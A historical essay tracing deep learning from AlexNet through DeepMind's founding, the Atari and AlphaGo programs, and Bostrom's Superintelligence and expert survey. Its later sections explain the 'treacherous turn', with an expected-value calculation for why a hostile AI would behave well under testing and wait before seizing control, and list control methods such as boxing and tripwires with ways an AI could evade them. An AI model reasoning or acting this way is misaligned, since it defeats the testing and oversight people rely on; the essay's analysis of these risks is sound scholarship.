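AlexNet took in a photograph as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 224 by 224 grid. It passed them through eight layers of learned weights and produced a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. It had about 60 million weights and 650,000 units, whereas Bostrom had reported in 1998 that backpropagation worked for up to a few thousand units.

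The first five layers were convolutional, a design that LeCun had developed in the 1980s. A unit in such a layer takes input from only a small patch of the picture. In AlexNet's first layer the patch was 11 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, so each unit had 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. Other units applied the same 363 weights to the rest of the picture, so a network that had learned to detect an edge in one corner could detect it anywhere. The layer had 96 such sets of weights, or about 35,000 weights in total. If each of its 290,400 units had used a separate weight for every number in the picture, the layer would have needed about 44 billion.

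The network learned which patterns to detect during training, without anyone specifying them. Many detectors in the first layer came to respond to edges at particular angles, and others to blobs of colour. Later layers combined these into more complicated patterns. In the last three layers, every unit was connected to every unit in the layer before, so the network could combine information from the whole picture.

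Krizhevsky and his colleagues ranked the choice of *activation function*, the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output, as the most important of the network's unusual features. Older networks commonly used tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1 when the sum is large. If the sum rises from 3 to 3.1, the output rises by only about 0.0009. Backpropagation works out corrections from how strongly each output responds to its sum, so a unit on this flat part of the curve shrinks the correction to about a hundredth of its size. After three such units in a row, about a millionth of the correction is left.

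AlexNet used rectified linear units, with the rule

f(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. A rise from 3 to 3.1 therefore raises the output by the full 0.1, so the correction passes through undiminished. On a smaller set of pictures, a four-layer network with these units reached the same accuracy six times faster than one with tanh, though the gain varied with the network's design. If AlexNet had trained six times more slowly, its run of five to six days would have taken a month or more, and researchers have to try many versions of a network before they find a good one.

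The network was also large enough to memorise its training photographs without learning anything useful about new ones. Each label picked one category out of 1,000, which is about ten bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits for setting 60 million weights. The team enlarged the training set by cropping each picture at many slightly different positions and adding mirror images. They also used *dropout*, a technique that Hinton's group had just introduced. For each training picture, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers. A unit could not rely on any particular other unit, so it had to learn something useful in combination with many different ones. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

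AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, which cost about $500 each when new. Manufacturers had designed such cards for video games, which require many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. AlexNet was too big for the memory of one card, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues put half the units on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers.

### The margin of victory

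AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 contest was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. The runner-up also averaged several programs. A single network trained only on the contest's photographs had an error rate of 18.2 per cent and would still have won easily.

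AlexNet was also tested on the photographs from the 2010 contest. The best entry that year had an error rate of 28.2 per cent, and researchers using other methods had since reduced this to 25.7. AlexNet's error rate was 17.0 per cent. This improvement of 8.7 percentage points was more than three times the 2.5 points that other methods had gained in about two years.

### Three causes

| Cause | Before | What became available, and when |
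|---|---|---|
| Data | Tens of thousands of labelled pictures in a typical set | ImageNet in 2009, with a yearly contest from 2010 |
| Computing | Processors too slow to train large networks on detailed pictures | Powerful graphics cards (the model that AlexNet used went on sale in 2010) |
| Training methods | Backpropagation and convolutional layers, both from the 1980s | Layer-by-layer training in 2006, rectified linear units in 2010–2011, dropout in 2012 |

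In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that deep networks had mainly needed far more labelled examples and far more computation. They called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Many researchers in the 1980s had instead concluded that deep networks were too hard to train from a random start.

The contest results only partly support them. The other entrants had the same photographs, and their error rates stayed above 25 per cent, so data was not enough without a method that could use it. Convolutional networks had existed for more than twenty years but could not perform at their best on small sets of pictures, so each cause made the others more useful.

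The contribution of the new training methods is harder to judge. For simplicity, AlexNet did not use layer-by-layer training, the advance that had revived the field in 2006. Bengio told Ford that a few years after 2006 his group had found that deep networks did not need it if they used the right kind of unit. Layer-by-layer training may have helped mainly by persuading students and companies that deep networks were worth trying. Rectified linear units and dropout did matter directly, but both were simple changes to a network that researchers in 1990 would have recognised.

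The breakthrough came in about 2012 because the photographs and graphics cards it needed had only recently become available. A team with the same ideas in 2005 would have had neither. By 2011 anyone could get both, and several groups were already training networks on graphics cards, so another team would probably have produced a similar result within a few years.

### The growth of computing

At the end of the paper's introduction, Krizhevsky and colleagues said they expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". GPUs are the processors on graphics cards. Researchers started using much more computing power for each system instead of just waiting.

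*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the number of calculations used to train each of 123 well-known systems. Between 1952 and 2010, that number doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with improvements in computer chips. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every 5.7 months. Over a decade, the older rate multiplies the number of calculations by about 50, and the newer rate multiplies it by about two million.

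Most of the extra growth in computing must have come from people using more chips, running them for longer or choosing chips better suited to the work, because chips did not suddenly start to improve three or four times as fast. All of these cost money. Cheap computing had helped deep learning succeed, and that success gave companies a reason to buy far more computing. Vinge and Bostrom had based their dates on trends in only the price and speed of machines, which did not allow for this change in spending.

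The study also helps explain the conflicting figures in Burden and colleagues' history. The 3.4-month doubling time in their text matches a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which used only 15 systems. The apparent slowdown in their chart after 2015 comes from two simultaneous trends that Sevilla and colleagues found. Computing used to train ordinary systems kept growing at its earlier pace, while large companies began to train a separate group of systems with about a hundred times as much. Only in this group did the computing double about every ten months. Both that rate and the division into two groups are uncertain, because the group contains just 16 systems, selected partly by intuition.

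Sevilla and his colleagues saw no jump in 2012 in the computing used to train AI systems. Their estimates hardly change if the new era starts in 2010 instead, and they had only 19 systems from before 2010. The growth in computing had no starting point as clear as the contest, which was a sudden event in computer vision.

### From the contest to the companies and the press

Within about two years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks. By 2015 better hardware, more layers and other improvements had cut the error rate by another factor of three, close to the human error rate on still photographs. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu all adopted the technique.

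Some of the world's richest companies now backed deep learning, which had previously been funded with half a million dollars a year, and they also hired its leading researchers. LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, and Hinton went to work for Google while keeping his connection with Toronto. Bengio stayed in Montreal, and in 2018 Ford described him as the only leading figure in deep learning to have remained entirely in academia.

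The speed of progress surprised even leading researchers. In 2014 Bengio was amazed by his own group's program for captioning photographs. He said that a year earlier he would not have expected it to be possible by then. The AI researchers on the 2009 panel had expected slow, steady progress, which is understandable given that Bengio did not foresee this advance even a year ahead.

Public attention grew more gradually. Hinton thought that deep learning had won over many of the best speech researchers before 2012, but that the image contest made the big impression on the public. Bengio thought that deep learning really took off somewhat later, and that by 2014 the conditions for rapid adoption were in place. If Bengio's dating is right, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in slightly better conditions in 2014 than Barrat's book had a year earlier, though a one-year gap can explain only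 part of the difference in their effect.

In 2018 Ford described "massive media exposure" for AI over the previous few years. Newspapers and television regularly carried warnings about superintelligence, alongside stories about lost jobs and biased algorithms. Interest in the new systems had given journalists a reason to report on what future systems might do, including the dangers that a few people had been writing about since 2000.

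### Whether the danger played any part

Concern about existential risk seems to have had no influence on the research that led to AlexNet. Hinton wanted to know how brains learn, an interest he traced to a school friend who suggested that the brain might store memories as a hologram does, with each one spread across the whole. Bengio had read a lot of science fiction, including Isaac Asimov's stories about rules for robots, but Hinton's early papers drew him to neural networks. Li was curious about intelligence and saw vision as a way to understand it. None of them mentioned wanting to make AI safe, or to reach superintelligence before someone less careful did.

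Burden and colleagues also treat the deep learning revolution as an "interlude" between two periods of safety research. Their interlude runs well past 2012 and includes the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go. But the separation between deep learning and safety research did not last. DeepMind made those programs, and its co-founder Shane Legg had argued about Friendly AI on Yudkowsky's blog in 2008.

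In 2018, Ford also asked the researchers about the danger. Hinton considered nuclear war and an engineered virus much greater threats to humanity than AI. Bengio was content for some people to study the question, but called the scenarios "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". LeCun was the most dismissive, and said that the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone, not intelligence.

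When Ford answered that Bostrom's argument was about badly chosen goals, LeCun replied that people would train machines to behave well, much as they bring up children, and would not have to write down the machines' values in advance. This was a better objection than the one about testosterone, because Bostrom's 2012 paper had given little argument that good goals would be hard to install. But it assumes that machines learn what their trainers intend, and in Yudkowsky's story about the tanks, a network trained to recognise tanks had learned to recognise cloudy weather instead.

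Opinions from 2018 cannot prove what anyone thought in 2006, but researchers who had worked on neural networks because they feared superintelligence would be unlikely to have called that fear science fiction once the networks were succeeding. Hinton and Bengio later changed their minds, and both began to warn publicly about the danger in 2023, more than a decade after the contest.

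## DeepMind and the people who linked the two histories

The two histories met at DeepMind well before the public took an interest in either. Shane Legg founded the company in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Unlike the researchers behind AlexNet, he had already been thinking about superintelligence and its dangers for years. DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, and within six years the company had produced some of the most famous results in deep learning.

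### Legg's thesis

Legg, a New Zealander, worked around 2000 for Webmind, a New York start-up that hoped to build a thinking machine. Its founder, Ben Goertzel, later wanted a title for a collection of papers on such machines, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". In 2008 Legg finished a doctorate in Switzerland with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*.

The thesis developed a definition of intelligence that could apply to any machine, however unlike a person. Legg took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess with a reward for winning. An agent π then has the score

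Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

Suppose a chess program always wins, earning the full reward of 1, but earns nothing in any other environment. If the shortest description of chess took 10 bits (it would really take far more), chess would have a weight of 1/1,024, and that would be the program's whole score. An agent that earned only 0.01 in each of a thousand equally simple environments would score about ten times as much.

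Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula also takes the rewards as given, whatever they are for, so a machine that earned its rewards by making paperclips could count as extremely intelligent, as in Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis.

Legg ended his thesis by discussing the dangers of superintelligence and arguing that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his work. In a written interview on LessWrong in 2011, when DeepMind was less than a year old, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He had also told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a project that waited for a theory of friendliness was unlikely to finish first, and starting a company was a reasonable step for someone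 who held both beliefs.

Hassabis came to AI from games. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article by Hodson from about 2019, describes him as a chess prodigy who wrote the successful video game *Theme Park*, then ran his own studio until he closed it in 2005. He decided he needed to understand the brain and took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. Suleyman was a friend from his school days. DeepMind's plan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

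### Thiel and the first money

In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk on building AGI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He proposed imitating the brain's general methods, such as the way it seems to learn during sleep by replaying experiences. He rejected both hand-written rules and copying the brain's physical wiring. His opening slide carried DeepMind's logo, the company's first appearance in public. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who paid for the conference.

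Hassabis gave a similar account to the *New York Times*, and Business Insider repeated it. He had prepared for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day.

Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, adds a link to the Singularity Institute. *Book Review*, a Substack post, recounts Mallaby's version, in which Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel. The accounts are consistent if the Summit brought the founders to California, Yudkowsky made the introduction and chess got them a second meeting. The accounts rely heavily on Hassabis's version of events. He spoke to Mallaby for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s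 New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. He refused to speak to Hodson, who relied on 25 other people, most of them anonymous.

According to Hodson, Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind initially raised. Business Insider puts his investment at about $2.25 million, roughly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time.

Thiel was not worried about losing control of AI. He had told the Summit in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long, since the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. A 2026 LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history adds that Thiel liked DeepMind as a contrarian bet. The institute had given up trying to build superintelligence quickly, but it had helped DeepMind, which wanted to build it, find a backer who wanted it soon.

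Tallinn had read Yudkowsky's essays and had become one of the main donors to work on AI risk. He took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, but his investment fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He has described such investments as a way to stay close to the people building AI and to argue for safety from the inside. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could turn out to be dangerous, rather than to make money.

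### Oxford, January 2011

Two months after DeepMind's official founding on 15 November 2010, Hassabis spoke at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute held it at two colleges from 14 to 17 January 2011 and invited philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers. The first day was a symposium on a philosopher's book about the unity of consciousness. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Swiss research institute had trained Legg, spoke about what theoretical computer science could contribute to the study of intelligence.

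Sandberg recalls that an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which would warn the public about AGI, circulated among the people who attended. Hassabis, the head of a company that intended to build AGI, was at this small meeting more than three years before the book was published. This does not establish that he read the draft or that it changed his plans.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported an informal poll of participants at a conference on machine intelligence, taken on 16 January. In the median answer, human-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2050. Only about three dozen people replied, and people who attend such a conference probably expect more of machine intelligence than most. Even so, few of those present seem to have thought that the next few years would be decisive.

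### How a program learned Atari games

DeepMind's first famous system combined deep networks with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The company described it in a December 2013 paper and more fully in the journal *Nature* in February 2015. Volodymyr Mnih, the lead author, had done his doctorate under Hinton in Toronto, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, another leading author, under LeCun in New York. DeepMind thus drew much of its technical skill from the small group that had kept neural network research going, and it also had a founder from the circle around the Singularity Institute.

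The program played games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. Its input was the picture on the screen, shrunk to a grid of 84 by 84 grey pixels. A single picture cannot show which way a ball is moving, so the network received the last four. Its designers gave it no descriptions of objects such as balls or bats. Convolutional layers, as in AlexNet, found useful patterns in the pixels, and the last layer produced one number for each possible joystick action. Each number estimated the total score from then on if the program took that action and played well afterwards, with later points counting for slightly less. This expected score is close to the quantity V in Legg's formula, for a single environment.

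Usually the program chose the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it moved at random, because it could not otherwise discover anything better than what it already did. After each move it compared its old estimate with a target:

target = points just earned + 0.99 × highest estimate for the new picture

Suppose that in *Breakout*, where a player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall, the network estimates that moving left is worth 5. It moves left, the ball breaks a brick for one point, and the network estimates that the best action in the new position is worth 6. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94. The old estimate was 1.94 too low, so backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

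The game's score replaces human labels. The training target includes the network's own estimates of later positions, so the value of a reward gradually spreads back to the moves that made it possible. A move that scores no points but leads to a promising position eventually gets a high estimate.

The program also stored up to a million past moves and trained on random samples of them, so it did not learn only from what had just happened on the screen. Hassabis had described something similar in his Summit talk, when he argued that AI should imitate the way the brain replays experiences.

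The 2013 version played seven games, beat earlier programs on six and beat an expert human player on three. The 2015 version played 49 games, using the same network design and settings for all of them but a separate copy for each, trained on about 38 days of play. It reached at least 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. In *Breakout* it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball broke many bricks by itself. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. Random play almost never reached the first reward, so the program had no rewards to learn from.

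Hodson also points out that if someone moved the bat in *Breakout* even slightly higher, the program would fail until it had trained thousands more times. Most tasks outside games have no running score, Hodson adds, so somebody would have to invent a suitable reward. The system was general in that one learning method worked on many games, but each trained copy was as specialised as a chess program.

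### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, which gave Thiel and the other early investors a return of 5,000 per cent. Accounts differ on why the founders sold. Hodson writes that they had plenty of cash and a plan to fund research by designing games, but that Google's wealth attracted them. The LessWrong *Book review* summarises Mallaby as putting more weight on a shortage of money. By late 2012 Thiel had declined to invest more, because the company had become expensive and its field too mainstream for a contrarian. Mallaby probably had better access to Hassabis's reasons, but Hassabis might prefer to remember having little choice about selling a company with this mission.

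The founders did not want Google to control any AGI they built. Hodson reported that in the year before the sale the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. His source considered this solid legal protection. So Google had accepted terms about dangerous AI before *Superintelligence* came out, because DeepMind's founders insisted on them.

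The board achieved little that outsiders could see. Google never published the names of the board's members, though one of Hodson's sources said DeepMind's three founders all sat on it. Later accounts describe a single meeting, at Musk's company SpaceX in 2015. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, and in 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks without granting it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory.

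DeepMind's health division, led by Suleyman, had already shown the limits of such panels. It had its own independent reviewers, one of whom resigned in 2017 over concerns that the panel was mostly for show. The panel's chairman disagreed, and said that members could speak more openly than company directors. Google took over the division anyway in November 2018, and partner hospitals had three days' notice. The comparison is imperfect because the health panel did not control the technology, whereas the Ethics Board was supposed to.

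### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Lee, a South Korean, had won eighteen international titles. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so a computer cannot look far ahead by checking every line of play. IBM's Deep Blue had relied largely on fast search when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but that approach had never produced a strong Go program.

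AlphaGo used deep networks to guide its search for moves. One network learned to suggest moves by training on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. Another network learned from the resulting games to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position. During a match, the program looked ahead mainly along the suggested moves and judged the positions they led to by combining the win estimates with the results of quick simulated games.

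Hodson reports that 280 million people watched AlphaGo's match, and that its victory came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) say that Hassabis began to receive wide attention with this match. In a conversation at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis suggested that AlphaGo may have been the start of the modern AI era. Someone from Toronto, where AlexNet was built, would more naturally choose AlexNet. *Superintelligence* had come out twenty months before the match, so AlphaGo cannot explain the book's first success, but it gave new readers a reason to read the book.

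### Did the worried people speed AI up?

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". One of his reasons was that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable talked about AGI. Altman was partly teasing a critic of his company, but the history of DeepMind's first funding round supports him on this point. Thiel supplied 70 per cent of the money, and the founders met him through the Singularity Institute's conference and probably through a personal introduction from Yudkowsky. Legg also took superintelligence seriously before anyone could make a career of it.

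It is harder to say what would have happened otherwise. Hassabis might have found other investors, since he had already started one company and had wanted to build a Go program since 1997. Finding them in 2010 could have taken years. It would have been much easier by the end of 2012, because a deep learning system had just won the ImageNet contest and the field was becoming more popular than Thiel liked.

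The rise of deep learning depended very little on these people, since AlexNet won the ImageNet competition without their help and the large technology companies then took up the method. Without DeepMind, researchers like Mnih and Kavukcuoglu would presumably have worked for one of those companies. Image and speech recognition would have improved at much the same pace.

There is a stronger case that DeepMind accelerated the deliberate pursuit of AGI. The large companies wanted better search, speech and photo software, while DeepMind hired talented people to work on general intelligence and gave them years to do it. In 2018 *Architects of Intelligence* called it the largest and best-funded project aimed specifically at AGI. Its sale to Google also helped prompt the founding of OpenAI as a rival in 2015. A few million pounds of funding in 2010 may therefore have brought forward the race to build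 AGI by some years, even if it did little to advance the underlying technique.

Safety research contributed as well. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at FHI before they helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce what they prefer, so nobody has to write down a reward in advance. Legg co-wrote with them the 2017 paper that introduced the method's modern form and tested it partly on Atari games. The researchers wanted AI to do what people intend. Ough writes that every major language model now depends on the method, and that it made those models far more useful as products.

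Most people on the two sides still had no contact with each other. A speaker in the podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls that before 2015 the people building AI and the people worried about it "mostly didn't talk to each other", and that each side thought the other crazy or reckless. That may well be true of the average computer vision researcher, but Hassabis was an exception. The episode places him among the hopeful builders, yet he had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2010 and at Bostrom's conference in 2011.

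The investors who had wanted to oversee AI gained little control. Tallinn's stake of about 1 per cent was worth some $6 million at the sale price and gave him no power to block the sale. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, he tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind himself and keep it from Google. Hassabis chose Google, which could offer far more computing power.

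## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2009 to 2016

When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, Bostrom was three years into writing the book that made the danger from AI widely known. He had begun it as a book about existential risks in general. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, reported that he had sketched chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but these came to seem less compelling to him while the chapter on AI kept growing. He eventually moved the AI chapter to its own file. Oxford University Press published the result as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* on 3 July 2014 in Britain and 1 September in the United States.

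### How the book came about

Sandberg recalls that the risks from self-improving AI turned out to be a much deeper and wider subject than Bostrom had expected. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers at the same time. The institute also used its conferences to meet AI researchers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote address at one of these conferences in September 2013.

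Deep learning cannot have prompted the book, or Bostrom's decision to concentrate on AI, because an early manuscript was already circulating at the Oxford conference of January 2011. He took five years to write the book and finished it two years after the contest.

Bostrom wanted academics to take the subject seriously. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied it, and that scholars stayed away for fear of being mistaken for one. He therefore wrote a dense and heavily qualified book. In the preface to the German edition, *Superintelligenz* (Bostrom 2014), he explained that he had placed every "might" and "perhaps" deliberately, and that many of his points were probably wrong, though he added in a note that he didn't know which ones. He claimed only that the alternatives were worse, above all the "null hypothesis" that people could safely ignore superintelligence for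 the time being. To refute that hypothesis, he had to show only that the danger deserved study, not that disaster was likely.

The book opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them build nests and watch for the cat. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind find taming very difficult to study, especially without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

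### What it added to the earlier papers

Khatchadourian thought the book's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life. He did not think Bostrom meant it to be deeply original. The seventh of the book's fifteen chapters is devoted to orthogonality and instrumental convergence, the two theses of Bostrom's 2012 paper. Much of the rest deals with questions the papers had treated briefly or not at all.

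Bostrom began with five possible routes to superintelligence: AI, software copies of human brains, genetic enhancement, implants that connect brains to computers, and better networks of people and machines. He concluded that AI was the most plausible. A digital mind would have large advantages over a biological one, because its owners could copy it, edit it and give it more memory or faster processors. Each improvement from genetic enhancement would take a human generation.

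He next asked how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. A "slow takeoff" would last decades or centuries, a "moderate" one months or years, and a "fast" one days or less. A slow takeoff would give governments and rival projects time to respond, whereas in a fast one the outcome would depend on preparations that people had already made. He expressed the speed as a fraction:

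rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of doing so.

Bostrom used the word "crossover" for the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than its makers do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team supplies 10 units of effort a year and that each point of intelligence takes 5 units, so the system gains 2 points a year. When it reaches 20 points, it becomes able to do AI research and adds one unit of effort a year for each point it has. The total effort is now 30 units, and the system gains 6 points in the next year. It then has 26 points, which raises the total effort to 36 units and the following year's gain to 7.2 points, and the gains keep rising.

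The result changes if intelligence becomes harder to add as the system improves. If the effort needed to add a point rises in proportion to the system's score, from 5 units at 20 points to 6.5 at 26, the system gains 36 / 6.5, or about 5.5 points, in the second year. The gain then shrinks a little every year and levels off at about 4 points. The system still improves faster than before the crossover, but there is no explosion.

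The argument therefore turns on how effort and difficulty behave, and neither is easy to measure. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review, collected three doubts about the answer:

- Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, looked for evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them, and found surprisingly little. If extra effort makes only a small difference, the crossover matters less.
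- Robin Hanson repeated his view that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. No project could improve all of them by working in one place, so he could not see how one project would outrun the world.
- Yoshua Bengio thought that AI might meet a wall of rapidly growing complexity, which human brains may have met already. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. Computers might then end up about as smart as people, but with faster access to knowledge.

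Bostrom disagreed with those who expected plenty of warning before superintelligence. Following Yudkowsky, he argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, whose brains are almost identical, is tiny compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Researchers might work for decades to reach the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, and cause no alarm until they were one step from something far beyond Einstein. The comparison is persuasive about brains, but it doesn't show that a machine at the village idiot's level would be close to surpassing Einstein.

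The book also named a danger that the 2012 paper had only touched on, the *treacherous turn*. Bostrom pointed out that an AI with hostile goals, if it understood its situation, would behave well until nobody could stop it, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It would therefore pass the natural safety check, which is to keep an AI in a closed environment, watch how it behaves and give it more freedom as it earns trust.

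A calculation like the one for Omohundro's chess robot shows why an AI might wait before trying to take control. Suppose that it values taking control at 100 and everything else at 0. If it acts now, it has a 5 per cent chance of success, so the expected value is 5. If it waits, it runs a 10 per cent risk that its makers replace it, but afterwards has a 90 per cent chance of success, so the expected value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or 81. A hostile AI that waited would pass the same tests as a friendly one, so the makers could not tell from the results which one they had.

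This applies only to an AI that already has a settled goal, understands that people are testing it and can hide its intentions without making a mistake. A less capable system might try to deceive its makers and fail, which would warn them, but Bostrom argues that nobody should count on this.

Bostrom sorted the ways of controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Most of the methods were familiar from older discussions, but presenting them together made their weaknesses easier to compare.

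| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing (capability) | Cut the machine off from the outside world | It may persuade its guards or find a channel they overlooked |
| Incentives (capability) | Make cooperation pay, for example through rewards | They fail once the machine can take the rewards for itself |
| Stunting (capability) | Limit its hardware or information | A machine weak enough to be safe may be of little use |
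| Tripwires (capability) | Shut it down at signs of danger | It may learn to avoid the signs |
| Direct specification (motivation) | Write down its rules or goals | People leave out things they care about |
| Domesticity (motivation) | Give it a modest goal with little effect on the world | "Little effect" is hard to define |
| Indirect normativity (motivation) | Have it work out the right values by some procedure, such as Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition | The first description of the procedure still has to be right |
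| Augmentation (motivation) | Start from a mind with acceptable values and make it more intelligent | The values may change along the way |

Bostrom thought that limiting a superintelligence's capabilities would help only temporarily at best, because he expected it to get round the limits eventually. This left the harder task of choosing its motives. To show how a direct instruction could go wrong, his colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep people safe and happy, which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

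A separate chapter compares four roles for a superintelligence. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out one command at a time, a sovereign acts in the world on its own judgement, and a tool has no goals of its own. Karnofsky had recommended the last of these to the Singularity Institute in 2012. Bostrom doubted that the choice of role would remove the danger. To answer a difficult question, a program has to search for a solution, and he told Khatchadourian that "agent-like processes" might arise within an oracle.

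The closing chapters consider what society should do. In 2003 Bostrom had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He now proposed that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, and that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage agreed with both principles but found little in the book about how to apply them. Bostrom did not say, for example, which technologies to slow down, or how to get competing companies to invest in one another. He also reached no firm conclusion on whether faster work on brain emulation would help.

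### Neural networks and dates in the book

Very little of this depends on how the machine works. None of the fifteen chapter titles mentions neural networks or machine learning. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, summarises about six pages of AI history in the first chapter. In this account, programs that follow hand-written rules for manipulating symbols had given way by around the 1990s to newer methods, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, which develop programs by a kind of artificial evolution. Many people found the newer methods more promising because they were less brittle and could learn from experience.

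Bostrom thus had a higher opinion of neural networks than Yudkowsky had in 2008, and than he himself had in 1998, when he doubted that backpropagation could train large ones. But in these pages he presented them as one approach among several, without indicating which was about to succeed, and the guide's summary does not describe 2012 as a turning point.

Bostrom was equally cautious about dates. He wrote in the preface that he was not arguing that a great breakthrough was close, or that anyone could predict its date with much precision. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive sometime in the century, but he was not sure. He made fun of forecasters who had been putting human-level AI about twenty years ahead since the 1940s. Twenty years, he observed, is soon enough to attract attention but far enough away for several unknown breakthroughs to happen first, and the forecaster may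 be retiring by then.

Summing up expert opinion, Bostrom wrote that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the 21st century, with some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. In 1998 he had argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the century. His expectations had therefore moved later, or at least become vaguer, as neural networks began to succeed.

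### The expert survey

The summary of expert opinion rested largely on a survey that Bostrom ran for the book with Vincent Müller, a philosopher who worked with him in Oxford. Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They wrote to 549 people in four groups between late 2012 and mid-2013, and 170 (31 per cent) replied.

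| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50 per cent chance | Average probability of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
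| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

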